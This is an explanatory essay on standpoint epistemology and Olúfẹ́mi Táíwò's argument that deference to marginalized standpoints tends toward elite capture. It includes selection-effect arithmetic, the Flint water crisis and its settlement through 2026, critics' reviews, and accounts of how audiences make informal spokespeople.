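# Elite capture of deference to marginalized standpoints

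## What is deference to marginalized standpoints, and what is elite capture?

Deference to marginalized standpoints is the practice of accepting oppressed people's judgments about their own oppression, on the ground that they are better placed to make them. It draws on standpoint epistemology, a body of mostly feminist philosophy about how a person's position in society affects what that person knows. Elite capture is the control of a group's agenda, or of resources meant for the group, by its most advantaged members. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò connected the two in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), arguing that habitual deference mostly gives authority to the most advantaged members of marginalized groups. Both ideas are older than his essay and developed separately, the first in feminist theory and the second in the economics of local government and aid.

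### Two answers to a survey

Elsabeth and Janie attend a college in a Manhattan tower, and both have classes on the top floors. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair and cannot take the stairs or the escalator, so she waits for the elevator. Her floor has no automatic door buttons, so she often has to wait again for someone to hold a door open. When the college runs a survey on accessibility, Elsabeth replies that the building is not accessible to people with disabilities and lists specific steps the college could take. Janie replies that she doesn't know of any problem and that things seem fine to her.

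The case comes from the philosopher Briana Toole, and Kai Milanovich (2025) uses it in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* to distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. Elsabeth knows more than Janie about this building, even if she is no cleverer or more honest, because she has to plan her day around doors and Janie does not. The general claim, which philosophers call the situated knowledge thesis, is that a person's social location, meaning their position in a social structure, affects what they are likely to notice and know. A social location is not quite the same as an identity. On Milanovich's account, night-shift workers have a social location, and so do people who ride the bus in a city where others drive. If Elsabeth hired a full-time assistant who could walk, the assistant would run into the same doors and gradually come to share much of her social location.

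Standpoint theorists add two further claims. The first, the epistemic privilege thesis, is that people low in a social hierarchy can be better placed than those above them to know certain things, especially about the hierarchy itself. The second, the achievement thesis, is that the most valuable part of this knowledge belongs to a standpoint, which people reach only through shared inquiry or political struggle. Everyone has a social location, but far fewer people develop the critical understanding of it that counts as a standpoint in the classical sense.

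In Milanovich's reading, Elsabeth does not have a standpoint yet, though she answered the survey well from experience alone. To develop one, she would have to ask, together with others, how she came to know what she knows and why it gets so little uptake. They might ask whether the problem is just a missing button or extends to the curbs and public transit she uses to get to class. They might also ask where she learned any shame she feels about her body, and whether her need for a safe and accessible bathroom overlaps with that of trans students, who might then become allies. Feminists usually call this kind of group work consciousness-raising, and it produces a different kind of knowledge from a list of broken doors. But the college asked for the list, and much of what institutions want from marginalized people is this more basic knowledge.

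Milanovich reserves "advantage" for what a social location provides and "privilege" for what a standpoint provides. Many authors use the words interchangeably, which contributes a lot to some of the disputes in this literature.

### Workers, women, and which women

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel's account of master and slave, which later readers took to show that the relation is better understood from the slave's position. Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and then Georg Lukács applied this to industrial workers. They held that workers are better positioned than owners to see that capitalism exploits workers and how it does so.

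In the 1970s and 1980s, feminists objected that Marx and Engels had overlooked the caregiving, cleaning and childbearing that make other labor possible, as Tilton and Toole recount in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*. In 1983, Nancy Hartsock rebuilt the Marxist argument around that work. She argued that women could see more readily than men that society enforces the patriarchal order, because women are penalized for stepping outside their role. Men could more easily believe that the order is natural, since that belief suits them.

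Women may not all share one standpoint. Patricia Hill Collins argued in 1986 that Black women could recognize the oppression of women more readily than white women could, because closeness to power might distort white women's sense of their own status. But as Tilton and Toole point out, an account of what Black women see in common can also overlook their differences in sexuality, disability and class. Dividing groups by every such difference would eventually leave each person with their own standpoint.

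The achievement thesis lets standpoint theory avoid assuming that all women have the same experience. If a standpoint is something people build together, it can begin from women's varied lives. Sandra Harding, who also held the theory to a demanding ideal she called "strong objectivity", treated the differences among women as a resource for building a standpoint. Not everyone accepts this solution, and Liam Kofi Bright would now drop the achievement thesis altogether. Either way, standpoint theorists worried that one part of a group would stand in for the whole decades before anyone applied the phrase "elite capture" to the problem.

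### How much better is the view from below?

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, claims that marginalization can give a person an epistemic advantage on a question, either because she has more evidence about it or because she handles the evidence better. Toole explains this kind of advantage with a borrowed example in which two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are epistemic peers if each is as likely as the other to get the sum right, meaning that they have equally good evidence and are equally competent with it. If one of them has drunk too much wine or never looked at the bill, the other has an epistemic advantage.

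The argument from evidence is that women are more likely than men to see sexism because, as the philosopher Quill Kukla remarks, sexist acts are more likely to happen where women are. Competence comes partly from experience, since someone who has met a pattern many times learns to spot it early. It may also come from having to understand the dominant group's world as well as one's own. Māori people in colonial New Zealand, for example, had to learn English to get by, while the colonizers could manage without learning Māori. People whom an arrangement hurts also have a motive to find out how it works, while those who benefit from it may have a motive not to examine it.

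Táíwò endorses Bright's argument that these basic contentions follow from ordinary empiricism and a minimally plausible account of how society shapes what people look for and find. But they are claims about tendencies, which have exceptions. Toole grants the philosopher Lidal Dror's point that oppressed people can also suffer from false consciousness and can have motives for not looking too closely at their situation. For example, someone may need to believe that the system is fair to cope with daily life.

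The sharper dispute is over whether outsiders can ever achieve a marginalized standpoint. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, reconstructs the pessimistic answer as an argument with two premises. The first is that only people in a marginalized social location can achieve the corresponding standpoint. The second is that people without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about matters of importance. The conclusion is that socially dominant people face such limits and that no amount of effort will remove them. Tilton finds explicit support for the first premise in the philosopher Sharon Crasnow, who calls marginalization necessary but not sufficient, and strong hints of it in Hartsock and Collins. Kate Manne's book on misogyny reflects the conclusion. It concentrates on straight, white, cis women because, Manne explains, her own privileged position limits how far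 she can reach. Tilton rejects the first premise, holding that men can achieve a feminist standpoint if they put in the work.

Sven Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, take the opposite view. They start from what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called outlaw emotions, such as a woman's persistent unease at a sexist compliment that she believes ought to flatter her. Her unease reflects something missing from her beliefs. They argue that some knowledge of oppression is irreducibly a matter of feeling, so people who are not oppressed cannot have it, even in principle. This is a stronger claim than saying that emotion is a quicker route to facts that detached reasoning could also reach.

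If they are right, the knowledge they describe belongs to people who have lived through the relevant experience and reflected on it, and not everyone who shares a demographic label has done so. The more closely a theory ties knowledge to lived experience, the less reason it gives to defer to a spokesperson who has the label but not the experience. The knowledge also doesn't obviously extend to questions of remedy. Elsabeth may know something about waiting at a closed door that Janie never will, but that doesn't settle which contractor the college should hire.

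### From a claim about knowledge to a rule of conduct

Epistemic deference means adopting another person's judgment because one thinks that person is better placed to judge. Nearly everybody defers to climate scientists, for example. Tilton and Toole call this practical deference, because a layperson with enough time and interest could work through the science. They contrast it with what the philosopher Sarah McGrath calls pure deference, where the listener can learn the truth only by taking someone's word for it. If Walter and Mossner's strong reading holds, deference to marginalized people will sometimes be pure. Tilton and Toole think the truths in question are open to anyone willing to work for them, and they recommend giving the testimony special weight instead. The listener counts it for more than usual but still examines the reasons behind it.

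Outside philosophy, people express the idea as instructions such as "listen to the most affected" and "centre the most marginalized", which Táíwò reports are ubiquitous in many academic and activist circles. In practice, following them means letting marginalized people speak and believing what they say. Táíwò thinks these are good ideas in many cases. The comedian Trevor Noah argued similarly on television in 2016, when he discussed Marco Rubio's opposition to abortion. He said that men know nothing about what it is like to be women, and offered this as a reason why men should not dictate what women do with their bodies. He was using a claim about knowledge to support a claim about who gets to decide.

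Moving from standpoint theory to deference requires assumptions that the theory does not supply. The theory concerns what members of a group tend to know, but a listener is usually hearing from one member. A listener who defers assumes that this person has had the experiences that produce the advantage in knowledge, that those experiences bear on the question, and that the advantage is large enough to adopt the person's verdict outright rather than weigh it.

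*Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry), partly answers the first of these questions. On its account, social location can serve as a proxy for relevant experience when listeners cannot observe who has that experience. That seems right. Someone who knows nothing about two strangers except that one uses a wheelchair should ask that one about door access. But the post treats this as a reason to seek out evidence from the oppressed, which it distinguishes from deferring to them fully. The proxy's reliability also depends on how the person came to be in the conversation.

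### Elite capture

Economists came to the idea of elite capture through a practical problem. Suppose a government in a poor country wants to help its poorest citizens. It might let village officials choose who receives the aid, since they know better than officials in the capital who is poor. But the village has its own powerful families, and the benefits may end up with them. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), by Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee, traces this worry to *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) and to the presumption people have drawn from it ever since that the lower the level of government, the more easily vested interests take it over.

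Their model of how this happens is worth a look, because it contains no fraud. Two parties compete in a district of poor, middle-income and rich voters. Some voters in each class are informed and vote partly on policy. The rest respond to campaign spending, and the only organized lobby, which belongs to the rich, helps pay for the campaigns. Each party then picks the platform that maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. A poor voter's weight is just the share of poor voters who are informed. A rich voter's weight is

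informed share of the rich + (ℓ × χ × G),

where ℓ is the fraction of rich people who contribute to the lobby, χ is the power of campaign money to win votes (which grows with the number of uninformed voters), and G is the party's chance of winning. If every voter were informed, χ would be zero and everyone would count equally.

In an invented example, 60% of the district is poor, 30% is middle-income and 10% is rich, and 20%, 50% and 90% of these groups, respectively, are informed. That leaves 64% of all voters uninformed, so we set χ at 0.64. If half the rich contribute and the race is even, a rich voter's weight is 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.64 × 0.5), or 1.06, against 0.2 for a poor voter. A rich voter therefore counts for more than five poor ones, and most of that gap comes from the difference in how many are informed, which exists before the lobby spends anything.

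Bardhan and Mookherjee found that theory does not settle whether local government is easier for elites to capture than national government, as has long been presumed. Poorly informed voters and a tightly organized elite make local capture worse, but other factors, including how close elections are and how effective campaign spending is, can reduce it. In one version of the model, decentralization raises capture in very unequal districts and lowers it in more equal ones.

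Bardhan and Mookherjee write of capture "by local elites". Táíwò took the term "elite capture" from writing on aid and first applied it to identity politics in a May 2020 article in the *Boston Review*. In *Whatever Happened to Identity Politics?*, Kang (2022) credits that article as an influence. In his essay on deference later that year, Táíwò defines elite capture as "the control over political agendas and resources by a group's most advantaged people". The Raven's *power to the people*, a review of his 2022 book *Elite Capture*, traces the label "identity politics" to a 1977 statement by the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists in Boston.

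Táíwò uses the term slightly differently. In the village, the elite are rich people and the prize is a public program. For Táíwò, the elite may themselves belong to an oppressed group, and the prize may be attention or the power to say what the group wants. The term can cover both cases because "elite" describes a relation between a smaller group and a larger one, a point that Bellum (2022), in *Elite Capture*, another review of the book, credits to the feminist writer Jo Freeman. A Black professor can be elite among Black Americans and still be the least powerful person at a faculty meeting. Bardhan and Mookherjee's rich citizens also have to organize and pay for their influence, whereas a spokesperson may receive deference without seeking it, from listeners who sincerely want to do right by the group.

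Suppose Elsabeth's college gives up on surveys and resolves to defer to wheelchair users on questions of access. It will not consult all of them. It might call Elsabeth, or a trustee who also uses a wheelchair, knows the president socially, and visits twice a year through a ground-floor entrance. Either call would fulfill the resolution on paper, so the resolution leaves open which wheelchair users receive the deference.

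## Why does Táíwò think deference empowers the well placed, and what does he propose instead?

Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University (not the Cornell philosopher of the same name), would expect the college to end up calling the trustee, even if everyone meant well. He makes the case in his 2020 essay and extends it in a short book, *Elite Capture* (2022). He accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology but objects to the habits people have built on them.

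### The phone call with Helen

The essay begins with a phone call from Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story she was planning. She said she was not the right person to write it because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered the story and her notes to Táíwò, who is Black.

Táíwò thought the offer was sincere but flinched anyway. Helen had misread who held more power in the conversation, since he was a tenure-track professor. The larger problem was that he had not grown up in the kind of neighborhood she wanted to write about, a poor, redlined one where banks had refused to lend because of who lived there. His race seemed to connect him to life in such a neighborhood, but neither he nor Helen had experienced it.

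He then explains how he came to be on the phone. For most of the 20th century, American quotas reserved legal immigration with a path to citizenship almost entirely for Europeans. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 let in more people from elsewhere but gave preference to skilled workers, and his parents qualified. That preference helps explain the money and class advantages he was born into, and why the Nigerian community that raised him was so well educated. His upbringing there helps explain his place in selective high school classes, which helps explain his access to university. He notes that about 112,000 Nigerian Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day.

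Many of the differences between Táíwò's life and the lives Helen had in mind also made him likely to receive her offer. He writes that if he had grown up in the neighborhood she was picturing, they probably wouldn't have been talking.

Táíwò suspects there is some truth in the more cynical explanation that people who make such offers only want to seem to favor change, or to distract from how much power they have to help others. But Helen was sincere, and that made no difference to who got the story.

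### The selection argument

Táíwò calls any setting where consequential decisions or conversations take place "the room". A newsroom is a room in this sense, and so are a bargaining table and Helen's phone call. The people in a room may differ from the wider group they belong to because of how they got there, which is known as a selection effect. In numbered form, his argument runs roughly as follows:

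1. People who practice deference give authority to whichever members of a marginalized group are in the room with them.
2. Getting into a consequential room usually takes some prior advantage, such as schooling, money or legal status.
3. So the members of the group who are in the room are, on average, better placed than the group as a whole.
4. On many questions of justice, the better-placed members of a group differ from the rest in what they know or in what would benefit them.
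5. So on those questions, habitual deference gives authority to people who differ from the group in a predictable direction.

The evidence about whom people defer to is mostly Táíwò's own experience as an academic and organizer. When people around him said they needed to listen to the most affected, they usually turned to whoever nearby best fit the category, rather than calling refugee camps or working with homeless people. This is one person's account, though anyone who has served on a university committee will probably find it believable.

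He has firmer support for the claim about access. The people injustice hits hardest are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work, or among the 44% of humanity that had no internet access when he wrote, and few of them attend conferences. In a passage that Bellum quotes, the book adds that 1.6 billion people live in inadequate housing and 100 million have no home.

Táíwò's argument depends most on the claim that a group's better-placed members know or want different things from the rest, but he defends this claim least. He says it would be naive to presume that a group's elites share the interests of the whole group. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that elites and other members disagree, and how much they disagree matters a great deal.

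Suppose a marginalized group has one million members, of whom 10% are well placed. If 1 in 1,000 of the well-placed members gets into the room, but only 1 in 100,000 of the rest does, the room will contain 100 well-placed members and 9 others. About 92% of the members whom listeners could defer to would then come from the well-placed 10% of the group.

The result depends only on how much likelier the well placed are to get in, which here is 100 times. With the well placed still at 10% of the group, other ratios give these shares:

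| How many times likelier a well-placed member is to enter | Well-placed share of the group's members in the room |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 100 | 92% |

A few filters in a row can produce a ratio of 100 because their effects multiply. Táíwò's path to the phone call went through an immigration preference, selective high school classes and university admission. If each of three filters lets the well placed through at five times the rate of everyone else, the combined ratio is 125.

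None of this yet shows that the people in the room misrepresent anybody. Suppose the group is a racial minority and someone asks whether security guards follow its members around shops. If 80% of the well placed say yes and 80% of the rest say yes, then 80% of the people in the room will say yes, which matches the whole group. Guards who go by skin color follow richer and poorer members alike, so a professor can testify about them as well as a cleaner can.

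Suppose a campaign must choose between demanding university scholarships and demanding cheaper bus fares, and that 70% of the well placed prefer scholarships, compared with 20% of the rest. In the whole group, support for scholarships is (0.1 × 70) + (0.9 × 20), or 25%. In the room, 70 of the 100 well-placed members and about 2 of the 9 others support them, or 66%. A listener who defers to the majority in the room will back a demand that three quarters of the group would reject. This can happen without anyone lying, and the people in the room may sincerely believe that they speak for everyone.

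The general rule is short. Let *s* be the well-placed share of the group's members in the room and *p* their share of the whole group. Let *w* be the level of support for some proposal among the well placed and *r* the level among the rest. The room then overstates the group's support by

(s − p) × (w − r).

In the scholarship case, the error is 0.82 × 50 percentage points, or about 41 points. In the security guard case, the second factor is zero, so the error is zero however skewed the room is. A critic who shows only that a movement's spokespeople went to better universities than its members has established the first factor but not the second.

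The same reasoning applies to knowledge. If few well-placed members have ever faced eviction, a room full of them will know little about eviction courts, even if their interests match those of the tenants who appear there. But the bias can also help, since a lawyer from the group may know better than most members which demands a judge could grant. The people in the room can therefore differ from the group without being further from the truth, but their views can't replace the group's own view of what it wants.

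### If the room stays as it is

Helen could write the story herself, give it to Táíwò, or drop it, so comparing the room with the whole group also doesn't quite match the choice she faced. A fair test would compare what would happen in a given room with and without deference.

Suppose outsiders run the campaign in the example, and 90% of them favor scholarships. If they defer to the group's members in the room, support for scholarships drops to 66%. They will still demand something other than what the group wants, but the discussion has moved toward the group's view, and the same shift could change the decision if opinion were more evenly split.

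Táíwò concedes that the person receiving deference may well be better placed to know than anyone else present, and that deferring is often an improvement on what came before. He says deference may be the best people can do while "holding fixed" who gets into the room and what power the room has.

Táíwò replies that these are the last facts anyone should hold fixed. Improving on the standards people inherited from what he calls global apartheid is a low bar. When the subject is social justice, the process that decides who gets into the room is often part of the injustice under discussion. For example, prisoners can't attend a campus seminar on freedom, and why they can't should be a large part of what the seminar discusses.

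This reply works against anyone who thinks deference is enough, but it is weaker against someone who wants to defer now and also change who gets in later. A newspaper could give a story to a Black professor this week and open a bureau in a poor Black neighborhood next year. To reject deference even as a stopgap, Táíwò has to show that it gets in the way of the larger change. The essay gives several reasons to think it does, but they are observations about how people behave, none of which he measures.

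### Attention, responsibility and trauma

In *Being-in-the-Room*, the abstract for an October 2020 talk, Táíwò (2020) separates the political consequences of deference (elite capture) from those he finds "morally corrosive". His criticism of how deference directs attention mainly concerns the political consequences. He argues that justice should be mostly about things like health care, working conditions and physical security, yet people in elite rooms have become expert in redistributing attention and speaking time. A campaign to read fewer white men and more authors of color may succeed completely while drawing attention away from the social system that marginalizes people of color.

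He calls the hope that such gains will spread "racial Reaganomics", after the theory that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. Academics from marginalized groups get prestige and jobs, and the benefits are supposed to reach the workers who clean up after their conferences. Bellum, who counts himself among these marginalized elites, lists the causes that flourish under this arrangement, including fair citation, fair tenure practices and fair rates for freelance critics. He says these are worth having. They are also what one would expect academics and critics to ask for, which illustrates the second factor in the formula above.

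Táíwò argues that deference gives the people who defer social cover for moral cowardice, because it shifts responsibility for work that everyone should share onto a few chosen heroes, and often onto sanitized caricatures of them. A spokesperson may see a particular matter more clearly than the listener does, but their overall view is just as limited by history as anyone else's.

He thinks deference can also harm the people who receive it. He cites the writer Sarah Schulman's observation that trauma and a feeling of superiority, though morally very different, can lead to similar behavior, such as overstating the harm in a conflict or treating someone else's independence as a threat. A community that never questions its spokespeople tends to magnify this behavior. In Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, an interview with Daniel Denvir, he adds that if he asks people to take the risks activism requires,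 the least he owes them is to treat them as persons rather than order them around.

Táíwò takes the appeal of deference seriously. Even a group's elites know what it is like to be ignored or talked over. Deference responds directly to that experience by giving attention and respect, which has value whether or not it improves anybody's knowledge. But he worries that people then learn mostly from the rooms where others slighted them, when they might learn more about society from the rooms they never had to enter, such as a prison cell.

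The essay's last charge is about trauma, and Táíwò says he offers it more as conviction than as argument. He has survived abuse and come close to death, and he very seldom thinks of those moments as educational. He accepts the achievement thesis, so he agrees that suffering can be raw material for understanding when people work on it together. But he would bet that it destroys more often than it builds. "Oppression is not a prep school", he writes. As he sees it, deference requires traumatized people to carry alone a burden that everyone should share. It also treats pain as a credential, when he would rather see his pain as something that connects him to most people on earth.

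This sits a little awkwardly with the selection argument. If the trouble with the room is that the people who have suffered most are missing from it, their suffering would seem to have taught them something worth hearing. A defender of Táíwò could reply that the room lacks their information and their interests, and that neither depends on pain being a good teacher. A tenant who has been through eviction court knows how the hearing went, even if the experience left her with nothing but debt. But if the information is what matters, it is less obvious that only the people who suffered can bring it into the room. A careful journalist such as Helen might be able to collect it.

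### Building other rooms

After a long discussion, Táíwò suggested to Helen that they write something together. This was a decent answer, and it freed them both from the roles of giver and recipient. But it still involved two professional writers and nobody from the neighborhood. By the standards he sets in the same essay, they would also have had to go to the neighborhood.

Táíwò calls his alternative to deference the constructive approach. Its aim is to achieve particular results, and whether the people pursuing them have avoided complicity in injustice matters little. He wants activists to work on institutions and ways of gathering information, and to try to redistribute resources and power directly instead of redistributing attention and hoping that the rest will follow. In the essay's main image, they should build new rooms and rebuild old ones, and spend less time directing the traffic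 within and between them.

The book contrasts this with "deference politics", which it describes as an etiquette of passing attention, resources and initiative to people who seem more marginalized than oneself (quoted in Rampant's 2022 review). It offers the PAIGC, the party that fought for the independence of Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde from Portugal, as a model of the alternative. The reviewer for The Raven retells the story of one member, Lilica Boal, who came from a middle-class Cape Verdean family and studied in Portugal. In 1961 she set off to join the independence struggle, leaving her young daughter with the child's grandmother, and spent time in a Spanish prison on the way. She later ran the party's school in Guinea and developed a curriculum closer to the lives of its students.

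Bellum lists what she and her colleagues did to keep the party's schools from serving the usual elite. They concentrated on children displaced by the war and made sure those children's basic needs were met. They fitted the timetable to local life, shared teaching materials with the surrounding community, and aimed for equal numbers of girls and boys. These measures all affect who can get in, so in terms of the worked example, they lower the ratio of the well placed's chances to everyone else's.

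### Flint, from 2014 to 2026

The essay's fullest example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The state had put the city under emergency managers, officials appointed to run cities in financial trouble. The managers switched the water supply from Detroit's system to the corrosive Flint River to save $5 million over two years, and did not require the treatment that keeps lead from leaching out of pipes (Michigan Public, 2025).

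Within a month of the switch in April 2014, residents reported discolored water with an alarming smell. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, which had a team of fifty trained scientists, maintained that the water was safe. After the American Civil Liberties Union circulated a leaked federal memo expressing concern about lead, the department produced a report that put lead within the federal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Táíwò mentions that Darnell Earley, the emergency manager at the time of the switch, is African American, as are many of the residents, but sharing a race with the person in charge did not protect them.

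Táíwò writes that the residents needed the lead out of their water, not someone to celebrate their oppression or understand how being poisoned felt. So they built a new room, in his sense, by working with scientists who had laboratories. They handed out sample kits to their neighbors, sent the water for testing, and showed that the department's report was fraudulent. By 2015 the poisoning of Flint's children was a national scandal.

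The Flint case is a less clear argument against deference than it looks. Residents broadly shared the experience of foul water, so it hardly mattered which of them spoke. An official who believed the first resident to complain would have done better than one who believed the department. But residents could not tell from the color or smell how much lead was in the water, and the officials were not inclined to believe them anyway. Laboratory results identified the poison and gave residents evidence that did not depend on anyone's willingness to take their word. Deference is a courtesy that the powerful can withhold, as they did in Flint. I think this is the better lesson of the case, as Táíwò might put it, and it concerns power more than the selection of who speaks.

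The pipes still had to be replaced after the contamination was proven. In 2020, Táíwò reported that the campaign was pushing pipe replacement into its final stage and had won an agreement on a settlement of about $600 million. Finishing the replacement and paying out the settlement took far longer than his account suggests.

Under a 2017 legal settlement with residents and advocacy groups, Flint had until January 2020 to dig up the service lines at roughly 31,500 homes and replace any made of lead or galvanized steel, Michigan Public reports. City crews inspected the last line on July 31, 2026, six and a half years late, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026) reports that crews excavated nearly 32,000 addresses, replaced more than 11,000 lead lines and capped nearly 1,400 others.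 Where owners refused access, crews disconnected the line. Melissa Mays, an activist who helped lead the lawsuit, had mixed feelings about the milestone.

EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the state environment department, also says Flint has met the state's lead standards for ten years. EGLE is the renamed successor to the department that left out the two samples, so residents have some reason to want others to check its numbers.

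Payments have been slow too. The first payments from the $626.25 million fund went out in December 2025, as Michigan Senate Democrats (2026) announced. By mid-January, 26,231 claimants had approved claims, and about half of them were minors during the crisis, according to Terry (2026), in *Flint Water Crisis settlement checks to continue being released Feb. 20*. An even split would give each claimant about $24,000 before lawyers' fees.

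Awards range from $1,000 for property claims to roughly $100,000 for people who were young children at the time and can show both lead exposure and related health problems, according to Michigan Public's report on the judge's order (2025). Payments in May 2026 still covered only property claims, with adult injury claims due to follow in June, according to Michigan Public's *New batch of Flint water settlement payments released* (2026). In late November, thousands of claimants were still waiting to learn their award amounts (Carmody, *Thousands of Flint water settlement claimants may learn award amounts this week*, 2026).

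The division of the fund is encouraging on the question of capture, because nearly 80% of it is for people who were minors during the crisis. Small children did not hand out sample kits or negotiate with the state, so the agreement does not serve only the people who did. The claims process is weaker. In October 2026 hundreds of people stood to lose their share because of incomplete paperwork, according to Carmody (2026), in *Incorrect social security numbers and other issues threaten hundreds of Flint water crisis settlement claims*. Paperwork also filters people, usually in favor of those with a settled address and someone to help them with forms.

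The campaign won clean pipes and money, which is more than most acts of deference achieve. But Táíwò chose an example that had already gone fairly well, and one success can't show how often the constructive approach works. The residents also had to gain access to existing institutions as well as build new ones, because they needed laboratories to find the lead and a legal settlement to bind the city to replace its pipes.

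### Would the new rooms be captured too?

Some reviewers on the left think Táíwò is too kind to identity politics. He holds that elites hijacked a sound idea that the Combahee River Collective set out in 1977. The summary of Oduor's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?* raises the question of whether identity politics belonged to elites all along. In Damage's *"Uncaptured" Identity Politics is No Substitute for a Politics of Class*, the reviewer compares Táíwò to libertarians who blame every failure of capitalism on "crony capitalism" and promise that a clean version would work wonderfully.

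The comparison has some force. The Collective was small and had little money, so it offered elites little to capture, and its example doesn't show that a large, well-funded movement could stay the same. But the selection argument doesn't depend on this history. If the well placed are more likely to get into the room and want different things from the rest of their group, deference will favor them.

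John-Baptiste Oduor also complains that the book is too abstract. In Táíwò and Oduor (2022), *Is It Worth It?*, an exchange that followed the review, he objects to using the independence movement in Guinea-Bissau to explain the manners of small activist groups in the United States. He says that social structures work differently across places and periods, and that activists need to know the constraints they face. Táíwò replies that Oduor mistakes a lack of Marxist vocabulary for a lack of Marxist substance. He also denies that the book blames individuals for bad choices, since it describes elite capture as "a kind of system behavior" and explicitly not as a conspiracy.

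That answers the charge of moralizing better than the charge of abstraction. The PAIGC was fighting a colonial army and running schools for displaced children. A tenants' group in Ohio has different problems, and its members will not learn how to get their landlord to negotiate from an account of Boal's life.

The reviewer in The Raven criticizes Táíwò for what he leaves out about individuals. Táíwò writes of "the rooms history has built for us", but the reviewer objects that particular people built those rooms and had reasons to. Táíwò is also wary of explaining behavior by what people believe. In the fable of the emperor's new clothes, he argues, a merchant may praise the clothes because it is safe to do so, without believing that they exist. The reviewer answers that the merchant must at least believe that silence would be dangerous. And when Táíwò says that people can sometimes ignore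 the demands of social structures, he seems to need an account of what those people are thinking.

I find this convincing as far as it goes, and many readers will too. It doesn't affect the selection argument, because filters work whatever anyone believes. But it matters for the constructive approach, which depends on someone deciding to start. In Flint, Melissa Mays was among those who did, and anyone hoping to repeat what they achieved would want to know why they began and what kept them going through the years of delay.

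The hardest objection comes from Táíwò's own theory that almost everything in social life tends toward elite capture. Since "elite" is a relative term, a new room will have an elite from its first meeting, made up of the people who have time to attend and can follow the discussion. Oduor applies this objection to Táíwò's proposal for a global program of climate justice. Technocrats and officials would have to plan the program, and most people, who think of political authority as belonging to their own country, might well see it as another case of elite capture. Oduor raised this in reply to Táíwò's response, and the exchange ends without an answer.

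Bellum applies the same worry to the book itself. A Georgetown professor wrote it, prestigious magazines praised it, and a corporate training course might hand out extracts. This irony weakens Táíwò's argument only a little, because he isn't asking readers to take his word for anything. They can check his premises, which they couldn't do if he had only claimed authority as a Black man.

Capture comes in degrees, which partly answers the general worry, because a new room can be worth building if it is less skewed than the old one. In the scholarship example, the well placed were 100 times likelier to get in, and support for scholarships was 66% in the room but 25% in the group. If better design made them only 5 times likelier to get in, they would make up 36% of the group's members in the room, still well over three times their share of the group. Support for scholarships in the room would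 then fall to about 38%. The room would still be biased, but most people in it would now choose the bus fares, as most of the group would.

Flint's sample kits suggest another way to limit the damage, which is to rely on tests that other laboratories can repeat. A lead test works the same way in a doctor's kitchen as in a cleaner's, so the finding depends less on who is in the room. But a test can't settle whether a movement should ask for scholarships or bus fares, and on questions like that somebody has to speak for people who are absent.

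The people who build new rooms are often well placed themselves, as Boal was. The reviewer for Against the Current (2023) takes the PAIGC to show that a movement with strong principles can make good use of some privileged members. Perhaps it can, but that depends on what holds those members to the principles. Táíwò says that builders should be accountable to people who are not yet in the room, but in the essay he gives those people no way to remove a builder who stops listening.

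## How do people come to speak for a group, and what happens when their interests differ from the group's?

A woman goes to a city council meeting to complain about traffic on her street. She speaks only for herself, but the council members note that the neighborhood is unhappy, and one asks her what the neighborhood would think of speed bumps. She is now a spokesperson, though her neighbors did not choose her and she did not volunteer. Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) uses a similar case to introduce "informal political representatives." Salkin uses this term for people or groups whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on public matters, although nobody elected them or selected them through a regular procedure.

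### How audiences make spokespeople

According to Salkin, an audience can make someone a group's representative just by how it treats her. It can do this in four ways: by attributing what she says to the group, treating her as a credible source about the group, relying on her word about what the group wants, or inviting her to stand in for the group where its interests are at stake. The audience need not realize it is doing this, and she has the role only with that audience and in that setting. Helen came close to doing all four when she offered Táíwò her story.

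Much can follow when people treat someone as a group's representative. At an exposition in Atlanta in 1895, Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white southerners that the wisest of his race thought it folly to agitate for social equality, and he pledged Black Americans' patient help to the white South. Black Americans had not voted to let him concede anything, but the exposition's organizers treated him as their voice, and so did President Theodore Roosevelt. Salkin counts even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of Washington's leading critics, among the audiences that gave him the role, since people can treat a man as a group's representative while deploring what he says.

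Some people become spokespersons against their wishes, which Salkin calls conscription. In *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, Emmalon Davis (2016) gives an example reported to her by a student, an African American woman who was the only person of color in a seminar on an article about Black males. When the discussion slowed, the professor turned to the student and asked what her experience with this would be.

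Davis is responding to the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who held that testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker too little credit. Davis argues that too much credit can also wrong a speaker if it comes from a stereotype about her group. The professor treated the student as interchangeable with other Black people. The extra credit is also limited to questions about the group. Davis quotes a Latina professor whose colleagues singled her out to make statements about the Latino population but otherwise ignored her research.

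This habit helps explain why listeners defer to whoever is nearby. If they think any member of a group can speak for the rest, they have no reason to ask how this one got into the room. Davis would rather correct the error by changing the places where marginalized people are so few that each has to represent the whole group. She doesn't want listeners to believe them less, since that would expose them to the injustice Fricker described.

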